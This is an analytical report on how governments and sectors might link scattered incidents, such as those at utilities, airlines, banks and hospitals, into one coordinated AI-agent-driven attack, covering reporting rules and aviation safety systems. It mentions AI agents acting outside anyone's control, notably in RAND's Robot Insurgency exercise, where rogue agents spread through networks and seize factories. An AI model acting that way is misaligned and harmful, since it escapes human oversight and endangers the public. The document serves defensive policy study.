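# Detecting coordinated AI-driven attacks by correlating incidents across unrelated sectors

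## What it takes to see one actor behind scattered incidents

A coordinated attack across sectors is a series of harmful acts that one actor carries out as a single effort against organisations in different parts of the economy, such as a bank, a hospital and an airline. Each victim sees only its own part of the attack. To detect the whole, somebody has to gather incident reports (records of harmful or abnormal events that organisations send to a regulator, an agency or a sharing body) and compare them across sectors that normally have little to do with one another. The US government has rehearsed this since 2006. AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, have made the problem more urgent because one operator can run many of them at once.

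An "actor" here may be a state, a criminal group or an AI system acting without anyone's instruction. People who compare incident reports usually cannot tell at the start which kind they are dealing with, and early in the work it makes little difference.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, one actor's AI agents steal logins at a water utility, alter maintenance records at a regional airline, move small sums through five banks and change stock data in a hospital pharmacy, all within ten days. With eight victims in four sectors, the incidents would be hard to recognize as the work of one actor.

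Suppose one actor attacks a utility, an airline, several banks and a pharmacy without killing anyone or shutting anything down. The utility resets its passwords and blames a phishing email. An airline mechanic finds an old part that the computer lists as new, and the supervisor assumes a clerk made a mistake. Each bank sees a few transfers too small to cause concern. The pharmacist finds fewer boxes on the shelf than the computer shows, assumes a miscount and corrects the record. These are all sensible guesses, because stolen logins, clerical errors and miscounts happen every day without a single actor behind them. The high base rate of such events (how often they occur before anyone considers evidence about the present case) helps hide the attack.

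### Linking comes before attribution

Linking two or more incidents means concluding that the same actor is behind them. It doesn't require attribution, which means naming the actor. A detective can be sure that the same burglar broke into three houses on a street and still have no suspect.

Security analysts work the same way. STIX, an OASIS standard for exchanging threat information, defines an "intrusion set" as a group of hostile behaviours and resources that analysts believe a single organisation directs. A "threat actor" is the actual person or group. Analysts may add new activity to an intrusion set before they know who the threat actor is.

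Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses three levels to link activity to an actor. Its analysts first group events that share a feature, such as a technique, an industry, a short time span or an indicator (a searchable technical trace, such as a network address or file name). They normally watch the activity for at least six months to avoid lumping unrelated, opportunistic events together, though they move sooner if a major incident yields a lot of good data. Once they are confident that a single actor is involved, they promote the group to a "temporary threat group". They give it a proper name only when they have strong evidence from several reliable sources.

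The invented case lasts only ten days, far short of Unit 42's six months. Unit 42's rule is meant for cataloguing hacker groups, and an agency with an urgent warning to issue could accept less certainty, but the rule suggests how long experienced analysts want to watch before they trust a link. The invented case also fits the criteria for grouping events poorly. The victims have no industry in common. The events happened close together, but so did thousands of others, and analysts can find a shared indicator only if the eight separate organisations happened to record it.

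Linking incidents can be useful even when the attacker isn't named. In August 2026, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported on a US federal advisory about attacks on industrial controllers in several sectors. The agencies said the attacks were probably reconnaissance for later disruption. They did not say who was responsible, but operators could still check their controllers.

### Six steps from an oddity to a warning

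Between the first odd event and a useful warning lie six steps:

1. Someone notices an event.
2. Someone judges it suspicious, and not just a fault or a slip.
3. The organisation reports it to an outside body.
4. An analyst compares the report with reports from elsewhere.
5. The analyst links some of the incidents to one actor.
6. An agency or sharing body turns the link into a warning that other organisations can act on.

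An incident that drops out at one step is lost to every later step, so the losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight victims has an even chance of getting through each of the first three steps, independently of the others. Each incident then has a one in eight chance of producing a report, so the whole attack produces one report on average, with no other to compare it with. The chance that reports arrive from at least two of the four sectors is about 18 per cent, assuming they all reach the same analyst.

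The second step, judging an event suspicious, is hard because it may require the comparison that comes two steps later. The airline supervisor, for example, would look at the maintenance record differently if she knew about the pharmacy. The Record's *Amid rising threats, NATO holds its largest-ever cyberdefense exercise* describes an annual exercise in which national teams often start from small anomalies, such as odd fuel-distribution logs or power-grid warnings at unexpected times. The organisers write the storylines so that no country can work out alone whether it faces an accident, a crime or a hostile state's deniable campaign.

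Responders did poorly at comparing incidents in the first big American exercise, Cyber Storm, held in February 2006. It simulated a campaign by a coalition of politically motivated hackers against energy, information technology, transport and telecommunications, and more than 100 organisations took part. The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Storm Exercise Report* (2006) concluded that responders coped well with single attacks but treated most incidents as "individual and discrete events". US-CERT, the federal team that served as the clearinghouse, received so much information that its staff struggled to both analyse it and keep everyone else informed. The participants also knew that an exercise was under way, a hint that a water utility would not have on an ordinary working day.

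In one Cyber Storm storyline, officials did connect the incidents. A state's security chief was dealing with a break-in at a medical records database and failures in state services from welfare to licensing. He consulted the states' ISAC (information sharing and analysis centre, a body through which organisations in one sector exchange threat information) and learned that six other states had similar trouble. The governor judged the threats to be coordinated and alerted the federal operations centre. The seven states were the same kind of victim and had one body to ask, which helped a good deal. The utility, the airline, the banks and the hospital in the invented case would each turn first to a different body.

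Eighteen years later the weak points were much the same. *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers an April 2024 exercise in which the agency and more than 2,200 participants played through a campaign centred on food and agriculture. Participants noted that a state might have to report an attack on its tax department to the Treasury, one on its health agency to the federal health department, and one on transport to other departments still. Evidence of a single attacker would therefore start out scattered across the government. Players who did report an incident heard nothing back, which gave them little reason to report the next one, and many organisations' lawyers and managers preferred not to report anyway because of liability and reputation. At the sixth step, ISACs complained that they sometimes passed a member's information to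 federal partners, who then asked them not to share it with their other members.

### Four explanations for a cluster

A cluster is a group of incidents close enough in time, place or kind that they might have a common origin. The similarity may be a coincidence, or it may come from a common cause, several actors using the same tool, or one actor.

People often underestimate how easily coincidence can make unrelated incidents look coordinated. A large country has many utilities, banks and hospitals, and in any ten days some of them will have stolen logins, strange transfers and wrong stock figures. Anyone who looks afterwards for one of each will find a set. Such a set suggests coordination only if there are more of these events than usual, or if they resemble each other in ways that chance would rarely produce.

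Incidents can have a common cause without an attacker, such as a faulty update that many organisations install. If the airline and the pharmacy both ran their records on the same database product, one bad release might corrupt both sets of records. A genuine attack can also occur among ordinary faults. After a run of technology outages across the United States in November 2026, officials attributed most of them to technical problems, but the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

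Several actors can also leave the same traces because they use the same tool. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI, under an executive order) describes attackers, in the plural, who use ARTEX, a framework that automates break-ins. One sign of ARTEX is the word "artex" in the text a program sends to identify itself to a website. Because this sign identifies only the tool, two victims who both find it may have been attacked by different actors. Unit 42 accordingly treats common tools and publicly available exploits as weak evidence.

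The remaining explanation is a single actor, and in the invented case the strongest evidence for it would be a direct link between two victims, such as a login stolen from a contractor at the water utility and later used to enter the airline's maintenance system. Even this would not be conclusive, since the thief might have sold the login. More than one explanation can also apply. Perhaps one actor hit the airline, the banks and the pharmacy, and someone else happened to steal from the utility in the same week.

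Analysts can miss a link by treating incidents caused by one actor as unrelated, or make a false link by attributing unrelated incidents to one actor. Only better evidence reduces both errors. With the same evidence, guarding against one means accepting more of the other. For example, an analyst who demands six months of observation will make few false links but will miss an attack that ends in ten days. If eight organisations are attacked and analysts miss the link, each organisation cleans up its own small incident and the actor carries on. A false link can send investigators after an enemy who does not exist, or lead them to blame a foreign government for a software fault.

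### What AI changes

Until recently, an attack like the hypothetical one would have needed experts in airline maintenance software, bank payments and pharmacy systems, all working in the same two weeks. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of such experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had broad, lasting effects, and that AI agents will ease this shortage. One operator can now run many intrusions at once.

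Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capability much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, participants with AI help had generally struggled, and the benefit was not statistically significant. If novices can now do what once took a skilled team, wide reach and technical competence are weaker signs of a single capable actor than they used to be. Coordinated attacks may become more common, but so may clusters of incidents caused by unconnected people using the same software.

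Speed matters too. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term because it compresses key stages of an attack. The FBI's listed signs of AI-run intrusions include fast decisions, rapid changes to requests that fail, and new account names within seconds. Victims have hours or days to file reports, so an actor whose agents finish with a victim in an afternoon could attack all eight organisations before the first report is due. The actor in the invented case takes ten days, perhaps because a slower pace makes the incidents look less alike.

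### Why the answer matters: RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

A government's response to an attack depends heavily on whom it suspects. RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published in October, describes four runs with different participants over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, the participants played the principals of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

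The crisis came in two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles, services were disrupted across the country, and similar reports were coming in from abroad. Nobody knew who had done it. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents, whose motives were unknown, were spreading through the world's digital systems and had begun to take over factories.

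In the first turn, every group argued about who was responsible, and their preferred responses to each suspect were incompatible. If China had done it, participants saw an act of war that called for an assertive response and moves to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks, which a government could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

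A two-hour discussion cannot predict what a real government would do under pressure. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials. But the conflict between the options came up in all four runs, and it does not depend on who took part.

The scenario was also easier than the invented case in one important way, because its designers told participants in the first briefing that they faced one massive attack. Only the attacker's identity was missing. Eight minor incidents at a utility, an airline, five banks and a pharmacy would never have brought such a committee together. The exercise is good evidence that attribution matters, but only indirect evidence about linking incidents.

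Some of what the participants wanted is relevant to linking incidents. They looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government can take those steps without identifying the attacker, but it has to know that an attack is under way. Participants also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive action. Smith and colleagues note that the government would have limited ability to observe the AI's behaviour directly, and would need the owners and operators of the affected networks to report what they had seen.

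## Cybersecurity incident reports

Most American companies that suffer a cyberattack do not yet have to tell CISA about it. A 2022 law will require several hundred thousand organisations to do so once CISA's final rules take effect. Until then, CISA hears from private companies if they volunteer a report or if another regulator's rules require them to send one.

### Who must report, and how fast

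The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require the organisations it covers to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA's 2024 draft rules would cover organisations in 16 sectors, from dams to banks, if they are too big to count as small businesses, and some kinds of organisation, such as hospitals and communications providers, whatever their size. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) gives an industry executive's estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. They would also have to keep logs and other evidence about a reported incident for two years, so an analyst who suspected a connection months later could still ask to see them.

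CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing its incident reporting rules, and then its own target of May 2026. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The government has not released the text, so nobody outside it knows how much CISA has changed the draft, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

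CISA's own rules currently require only federal civilian agencies to report incidents to it. Mascellino writes that no one else has to, but some companies must report to CISA under other organizations' rules. For example, an industry reliability standard requires electricity companies to report attacks on important grid systems to CISA and to their sector's ISAC.

Many other reports go to other agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to list all the federal regulations in *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026). It found 117, of which 48 require companies to report incidents, and the reports go to 27 different agencies. Fifteen of the 48 apply to finance, eleven to transport and four to health. None is specific to water, though GAO warns that its search may have missed some regulations.

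Companies listed on American stock markets must also tell their investors about any incident they judge to be material, meaning important to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives them four business days from the day they make that judgment. Unlike most incident reports, these disclosures are public. But they focus on how the attack affects the business, and a company can leave out technical details whose disclosure would hamper its response. An analyst could learn from them that a bank and an airline were attacked in the same week, but not much about whether the attacks were related.

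The European Union's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and water, requires organisations to report significant incidents in stages. An organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. It states in the early warning whether it suspects a malicious act, and adds any indicators of compromise it has in the 72-hour notification. This works better for linking incidents than a single report, because authorities get a quick alert first and searchable traces soon afterwards. However, the reports go to national authorities, so if one attack hit a Dutch port and an Italian hospital, the reports would start out in two countries' files.

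European companies may also have to report the same incident under data protection and financial rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, so that one submission could satisfy several laws. This would save companies some duplicate paperwork, but it would help to link incidents only if someone receiving the reports could compare those meant for different authorities.

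### CISA's revised form, field by field

CISA introduced a new version of its online reporting form on 9 November 2026. According to Mascellino, the agency's announcement said that better data would help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. CISA had given a similar reason when it applied for permission to use the new questions. Its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* lists "adversary campaign tracking", which involves linking incidents, among the benefits.

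The form's usefulness depends on what victims enter. CISA published a draft of the questions, the *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, during the approval process. The live form may differ in detail, but the parts that Pogorelec (2026) describes in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* are close to the draft. Earlier answers determine which later questions appear, so nobody has to answer every question.

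| Part of the form | What the victim enters | Use for matching across victims |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for report | Voluntary, or required by a named regulator | None (it helps to route the report) |
| Report type | First report, or an update with the earlier report's number | None, but it keeps one incident from counting twice |
| Contacts | Names and phone numbers, and any law firm or response firm that files for the victim | Little, though analysts can call with questions |
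| Victim | Name, type of organisation, sector and subsector | Shows whether a cluster crosses sectors |
| Summary | A short account in free text | Depends on what the writer thinks to mention |
| Incident type | Malware, error, hacking, social engineering, misuse by insiders, or other | Weak, because the categories are broad |
| Stage of response | From detection to full recovery | None |
| Harm to public health and safety | One of five levels | None (it helps to set priorities) |
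| Place in the network | Business network, critical systems, the zones around them, or unknown | Weak |
| Techniques | Entries from a standard catalogue, or a broader category | Moderate |
| Indicators | Technical traces, and how the victim detected them | Strong |
| Accounts and systems | Which ones the attack affected | Strong if two victims share an account or a supplier |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that played a part | Moderate, since many attackers use the same flaw |
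| Information affected | What happened to the victim's data | Weak |
| Attribution | Any suspected attacker | Weak, because few victims can know |
| Malware samples | Files, sent on a separate form under the incident's number | Strong |

The biggest improvement is that victims can now answer the questions about techniques by picking from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods. Without a shared vocabulary, one victim might write that somebody "tricked our clerk" while another reports "credential phishing", and a search for either phrase would miss the other report. If both pick the same entry, an analyst can find the two reports together. A shared technique is only weak evidence of a shared actor, but it gives the analyst somewhere to start. Victims who don't know the catalogue can choose a broader category instead, which is easier for an organization like a small water utility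 but less useful to the analyst.

Indicators and malware samples are much better for matching. If a water utility and an airline both report the same unusual network address or send in the same malicious file, the analyst has something specific to investigate. But a victim is least likely to have these on the first day. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require even federal agencies, which have to report, to supply indicators only if they know them at the time. To send a file, the victim must first submit the report and then use its number in the separate form.

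The question about public harm could make it harder to link reports. Its lowest level covers both "no impact" and "unknown impact", and all eight victims in the invented case would choose it, if they reported at all. CISA wants the new questions to help it track campaigns and decide which reports to look at first. Sorting by harm is sensible for a busy office, but it would put all eight reports last.

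The draft's incident types also include human and technology errors, such as a misconfigured system. This category helps analysts find a common cause. However, a victim who mistakes an attack for an error may file it there, and an analyst who searches only for hacking will not see it.

### Where reports get lost

All the mandatory schemes have a reporting threshold. CIRCIA will apply to substantial incidents, the SEC's rule to material ones and NIS2 to significant ones. The definitions differ, but they mostly measure the harm from one incident at a time. An attacker who does a little damage to each of eight victims can stay below every threshold, however serious the total harm, and no single victim can add it up.

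The electricity sector shows how few reports a high threshold can produce. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultancy's review of the reporting rules, says that electricity companies filed sixteen reports with CISA in the first four years of their reliability standard, and that none described an incident that met the standard's definition of "reportable". Perhaps attackers seldom got far into the grid in those years, or perhaps the definition is too narrow to catch them. Either way, four reports a year is very little material in which to look for a pattern.

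The deadlines are also less strict than they sound. CIRCIA's 72 hours will start when an organisation reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred, not when the break-in happens. Suppose the water utility in the invented case realises on the eighth day that somebody has been using stolen logins, and takes the full 72 hours to report it. CISA gets the report on the eleventh day, after the ten-day attack has ended. If the utility never sees more than an ordinary phishing email, the 72-hour period never begins.

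Voluntary reports have no deadline. CISA estimates that the new form takes 30 minutes, including the time to gather the information. That is not much for a company that wants help with a serious attack in progress, but it is a lot to ask of somebody who has just reset a few passwords and considers the matter closed. The government seems to know that it receives too few reports. On 7 December 2026 the White House told regulators to find ways to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Companies also want Congress to renew the 2015 information-sharing law, which gives them legal protection when they share indicators.

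Companies that do report incidents may have to do so several times, in several formats. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a 2023 government count of 13 forms and 10 websites, with only three of 22 agencies willing to accept another agency's form. This causes both false links and missed links between incidents, though people usually discuss it as a burden on companies. One incident at a bank may appear in three agencies' files with different dates and descriptions, and an analyst who combines the files could take it for three incidents and link them falsely. Two incidents by the same actor may go to different agencies on forms that share almost no fields, and the analyst is then likely to miss the link.

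CISA intends to share some of the reports it receives with other regulators, under agreements with them, so that a company can file once. CIRCIA will also require federal agencies to forward the incident reports they receive to CISA. This requirement could be more useful for linking incidents than the 72-hour deadline, because it would bring reports from many sectors to one place. Analysts would still have to make sense of the different formats.

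### The dispute over harmonisation

Industry objects to CIRCIA mainly because it adds another report to an already long list. GAO has held three panels with company and trade association representatives, in May 2025, September 2025 and July 2026, and heard much the same complaint each time. Agencies define an incident differently, set different deadlines and ask for different details. Several participants in the earlier panels said that duplicate reports take time away from stopping the attack or improving their defences.

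In the clearest example, finance participants on the third panel described a single incident that a firm might have to report to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under proposed rules, and within four business days under the SEC's rules. Each set of rules defines a reportable incident differently.

GAO's panels are good evidence of the kinds of problems the rules cause, but weak evidence of how serious those problems are. The third panel had six members, whom GAO picked from organisations that had already commented on CIRCIA or harmonisation. As Ampyx Cyber points out, "several" in GAO's account of that panel means three people and "a few" means one or two. GAO's count of 48 rules is more reliable, but no company is subject to all 48, and GAO calls the overlaps only "potentially duplicative".

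The government replies that CIRCIA will reduce the duplication. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into making the final rules fit existing requirements. CISA has said it wants to let financial firms satisfy both sets of rules with one report where the two are similar enough. Some of the critics, participants in GAO's second panel, thought the expected rule might help streamline others. The electricity sector already has a small example of this, since companies can use the Department of Energy's incident form to file the reports that the reliability standard requires.

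The government's record gives companies some reason to doubt Cairncross's assurance. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security made eight recommendations for harmonising incident reports, including common definitions and deadlines. By May 2026 it had not reported any progress on them, according to GAO. A forum meant to help regulators coordinate their cybersecurity rules has been inactive since late 2024. Companies cannot check the assurance until the White House releases the final text of CIRCIA's rules.

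Healey thinks both sides should have started with the purpose of the reports. He argues that harmonisation will keep failing until governments decide what that purpose is, because it determines how fast a report has to arrive and what should be in it. His argument applies well to linking incidents. An analyst looking for one actor behind many incidents needs quick, rough reports with indicators from as many victims as possible, even when the incidents are small. An investor needs a considered account of a large incident and can wait a few days for it, so a single form with a single deadline would serve at least one of them badly.

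Companies also want shorter forms, which conflicts to some extent with analysts' wish for detail. When CISA consulted on its new questions, one commenter asked it to delete or cut back several of them, including those about each affected system. CISA dropped a question about violations of law, which analysts don't need. It also agreed to let victims of destructive attacks describe similar systems as a group, but kept the detailed questions for systems that had contributed to the damage. That seems a fair compromise, though victims will not always know in the first days which systems those were.

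The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2024) proposes a system that might satisfy both sides better. Every organisation would answer the same few core questions, plus others that depend on the type of incident, and government systems would handle the answers in a standard machine-readable format such as STIX. Software could then compare the core answers across all sectors. Linking related incidents would require the core answers to include at least one specific trace, such as a network address, because sector and incident type alone would match thousands of unrelated reports.

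### What the water utility would write

The utility in the hypothetical case attributed the stolen logins to a phishing email and will most likely not report them to anyone outside. GAO found no federal incident reporting rule specific to water, and CIRCIA is not yet in force. Even when it is, the utility may be too small to be covered, and a few stolen logins with no visible damage may not count as a substantial incident.

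Suppose the utility's IT manager files a voluntary report anyway, the day after she resets the passwords. She selects the water sector and social engineering, marks the incident as fully resolved, and lists the harm as "no impact/unknown" and the location as the business network. Under techniques, she picks phishing and the use of valid accounts. If she has checked the login records, she can add the network address the thief connected from. Only that answer is likely to distinguish her report from thousands of others.

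CISA's analysts could search the utility's report, and so could any regulator that CISA sent it to. The draft form names regulators for electricity, nuclear power, transport and shipping, but none for water. The utility can track its report through the portal, but the airline, the banks and the hospital cannot look it up. They may not have reported their own incidents to CISA, since they too have probably taken them for routine errors.

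The manager might also leave out the detail an analyst would most need to connect her report to another incident. Suppose the stolen login was a contractor's, and the thief later used it at the airline. The form has a place for affected accounts, but CISA asks people to include personal information only when it is necessary to understand the incident. If the manager thinks she is dealing with a routine phishing email, she probably won't consider the contractor's name necessary. She would write only that a login was stolen, and an analyst who later heard about the break-in at the airline would have no name to search for.

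## Aviation safety and security reports

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report many problems of a kind that most companies would never mention to CISA. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 every working day, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Britain, Canada, Brazil and Japan have similar systems. Aviation's reports would therefore seem the most likely of any industry's to expose an attack made up of small oddities.

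Aviation safety reporting systems are used to find recurring hazards. To protect the people who report, they remove details that an analyst would need to link incidents to one actor. Reports about deliberate acts mostly go through separate channels, and the rules for these are still changing.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided an accident similar to the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. According to NASA's *ASRS CyberSecurity* (2021), the pilots told their company, but no mechanism existed for telling other airlines. The FAA and NASA started ASRS in April 1976 to provide one.

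The FAA asked NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that pilots would not trust a system run by the agency that punishes them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The FAA also will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they report it to NASA within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

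In 2023, the FAA learned from an ASRS alert that the pilots' and controllers' charts showed aircraft circling in different directions while waiting at a navigation beacon, and it arranged a correction. An error on a chart remains until someone fixes it, so any crew that uses the chart may report the problem, and the FAA can correct it without knowing who reported it. An attacker, however, can do something different to each victim, so to link the incidents an analyst usually needs to know who the victims were, exactly when each incident happened and what the victims had in common.

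### How a report loses its identifying details

Two ASRS analysts read each report within five working days and decide how to handle it. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert somebody who can fix it, leaving out identifying details. They combine separate reports of the same event into one record, and sometimes phone a reporter to clarify a point. When they finish, they return the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, as proof of filing. NASA then deletes its copy of those details and destroys the original report. Fewer than 20 per cent of reports reach the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

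A public record gives the month of an event but not the day or the airline. Suppose two records from the same month each describe a worn part that a maintenance computer listed as new. An analyst cannot tell whether they came from one airline or two, or whether the events were a day or four weeks apart. Nobody can ask the mechanics who filed the reports, because NASA no longer knows who they are.

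The best time to link incidents is while ASRS staff still have the complete reports. But the staff are pilots, controllers and mechanics who are looking for safety problems, and they may see a report too late. A mechanic who finds a suspicious part on the third day of a ten-day attack can file on day 13 and still qualify for the FAA's waiver, and the staff might not read the report until day 20.

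NASA forwards aviation safety reports that contain evidence of a crime to the Justice Department and the FAA. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, specifies that these reports keep their identifying details. Those details help investigators correlate incidents only if the report already looks like evidence of a crime.

Security agencies seem to make little use of ASRS. Of about 230 searches that its staff ran on request between 2014 and 2023, the Department of Homeland Security requested one. This is weak evidence, though, since anyone can search the public records online without asking the staff.

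NASA could keep more information, such as a coded label for each airline, which would show analysts when two reports came from the same airline. But a reversible code would weaken the promise of confidentiality, and without that promise many of the 106,087 reports would not have been filed. For a system meant to find hazards, keeping less is probably the right choice.

### Pooled safety data in the United States and Europe

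The FAA and the aviation industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007 to look for trends across many organisations' data. According to its *Overview*, ASIAS combines the FAA's data with airlines' private safety data, manufacturers' data and public sources. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the airlines' data in de-identified form. NBAA (2019), the business aviation association, reported that 47 airlines and 88 business aircraft operators were taking part by April 2019.

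ASIAS is better placed than ASRS to detect the same anomaly at several airlines because it has routine data as well as voluntary reports. But according to ASIAS's *About* page, its founders won the airlines' trust by guaranteeing that sensitive data would be used only to advance safety. An investigator looking for an attacker would have to show that the search counted as safety work.

The separation between safety and security reporting has since loosened a little. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) describes a successor to the ASIAS board, with a shared registry in which members could enter both safety and security issues. The FAA proposed to keep the entries from the public and restrict how other agencies could obtain them, but these protections would not cover information about possible crimes or intentional misconduct. The registry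 is for problems that could affect a whole segment of the industry or several companies in it, so an airline with one wrong maintenance record would have little reason to enter it.

In Europe, Regulation 376/2014 (European Union, 2014) requires aviation professionals to report occurrences that endanger an aircraft, or would if not corrected. The reports go into a European Central Repository, which has collected more than 350,000 of them, according to ICAO's *Experience on Aviation Safety Reporting and Intelligence*. The repository gives analysts a common list of occurrence types across many countries, and it relies less on voluntary reports than the American systems do. Outside parties get only anonymised information.

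### Safety reports and security reports

Aviation authorities distinguish safety, which mainly concerns accidents and errors, from security, which concerns deliberate harm. The person who notices something odd often can't tell whether it is a safety or a security problem.

The European Commission considers that Regulation 376/2014 prohibits sharing safety reports with security authorities. It gives this view in its reasons for a July 2026 regulation, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1821* (2026). The Commission therefore wants two reports for events that may concern both safety and security, such as fires or lasers pointed at aircraft.

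The July regulation also added a new type of safety occurrence, "abnormal behaviour of a system due to an information security incident", from 17 August 2026. The Commission wants this to cover accidental incidents, including malware infections, but not every deliberate attack. *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security* (Papageorgiou, 2026), a notice on the website of the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, gives distributed denial-of-service incidents as an example, though these floods of traffic that overwhelm a system are usually deliberate. An airline would struggle to tell on the first day whether the cause of a system's abnormal behaviour was accidental or deliberate.

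The EU's Part-IS rules on information security depend less on intent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023) requires an airline to notify its aviation authority as soon as it learns of an incident or vulnerability that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, and to send a report within 72 hours. The airline must also tell the organisation that designed the affected system. A software supplier that hears from two airlines might connect their incidents before any government does.

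If a report comes from an operator that the state has designated as essential, Part-IS also requires the aviation authority to pass relevant information to the national cybersecurity contact point, which deals with other sectors too. Airlines must also keep records of events that they may need to reassess for signs of an incident they missed. These records could help if someone suspects an attack weeks later.

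Part-IS has applied to airlines and maintenance companies since 22 February 2026, but EASA's guidance gives them another 18 months to comply fully, according to Mondaq's *Civil aviation cybersecurity EASA Part-IS sets new information security obligations*. Switzerland, which applies the same rules, had received 68 organisations' security manuals by late April and approved ten. Organisations there report all reportable cyber incidents to the national cyber hub and also report those that affect safety to the European safety database, according to Schnyder's *Update on Part-IS* (2026). They can tick a box in the hub to notify the aviation regulator automatically.

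A separate European system for security reports will start on 1 January 2028. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/247* (2026) sets a reporting deadline of 24 hours for incidents with a serious and immediate impact on security, and 72 hours for other serious ones. Companies will report everything else monthly, so a minor incident in a ten-day attack could easily reach the authorities after the attack had ended. The form has fields for the exact date and time, which ASRS removes, but none for indicators. Security authorities may share reports with their safety counterparts but don't have to.

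In the United States, the FAA leads on aviation safety and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) on security. Around the end of 2021, TSA told airlines and airports to report cyber incidents to CISA within 24 hours. The Record's *Experts push back on TSA's 24-hour cybersecurity incident reporting rule* describes the industry's objections. *Security Policy Alert*, from the airport executives' association AAAE, reports that TSA had already doubled the time allowed, narrowed the definition of an incident and separated cyber reports from reports of other suspicious activity. An airport that found a stranger in a hangar and a stolen login on the same day would therefore report them under different rules.

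CISA can compare these reports with those it gets from other sectors. TSA (2022) requires each airport to have a cybersecurity coordinator whom TSA and CISA can reach at any hour, so analysts can ask questions. TSA (2023) announced further cybersecurity requirements and listed incident reporting among the existing ones. TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2026) states that rail and transit operators now have 72 hours to report incidents, but it does not cover aviation.

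Companies are not always sure which agency's rules apply. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA and TSA cooperate well, but that TSA has not clearly defined its own role. Three of the 11 organisations GAO interviewed had trouble understanding that role, and three others said TSA's 2023 requirements had confused companies that expected such rules to come from the FAA. TSA later clarified that those requirements exclude anything that contributes to an aircraft's airworthiness. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common the confusion is, but a maintenance computer is the kind of system that could cause it.

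### How aviation traced satellite-navigation interference

Aviation has had one clear success at connecting scattered incidents, which involved interference with satellite navigation. Satellite signals are faint by the time they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). The crew sees a warning, or a map that shows the aircraft in the wrong place. To a single crew, this can look like a faulty receiver.

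People outside the cockpit can compare data from many aircraft. Airliners regularly broadcast their identity, position, altitude and speed through a system called ADS-B, which helps controllers track them. Anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up these broadcasts, and volunteers around the world pool them online. The broadcasts also include the aircraft's own estimate of how accurate its position is. If that estimate suddenly worsens for aircraft from ten airlines in the same area, a shared cause is more likely than ten separate navigation faults.

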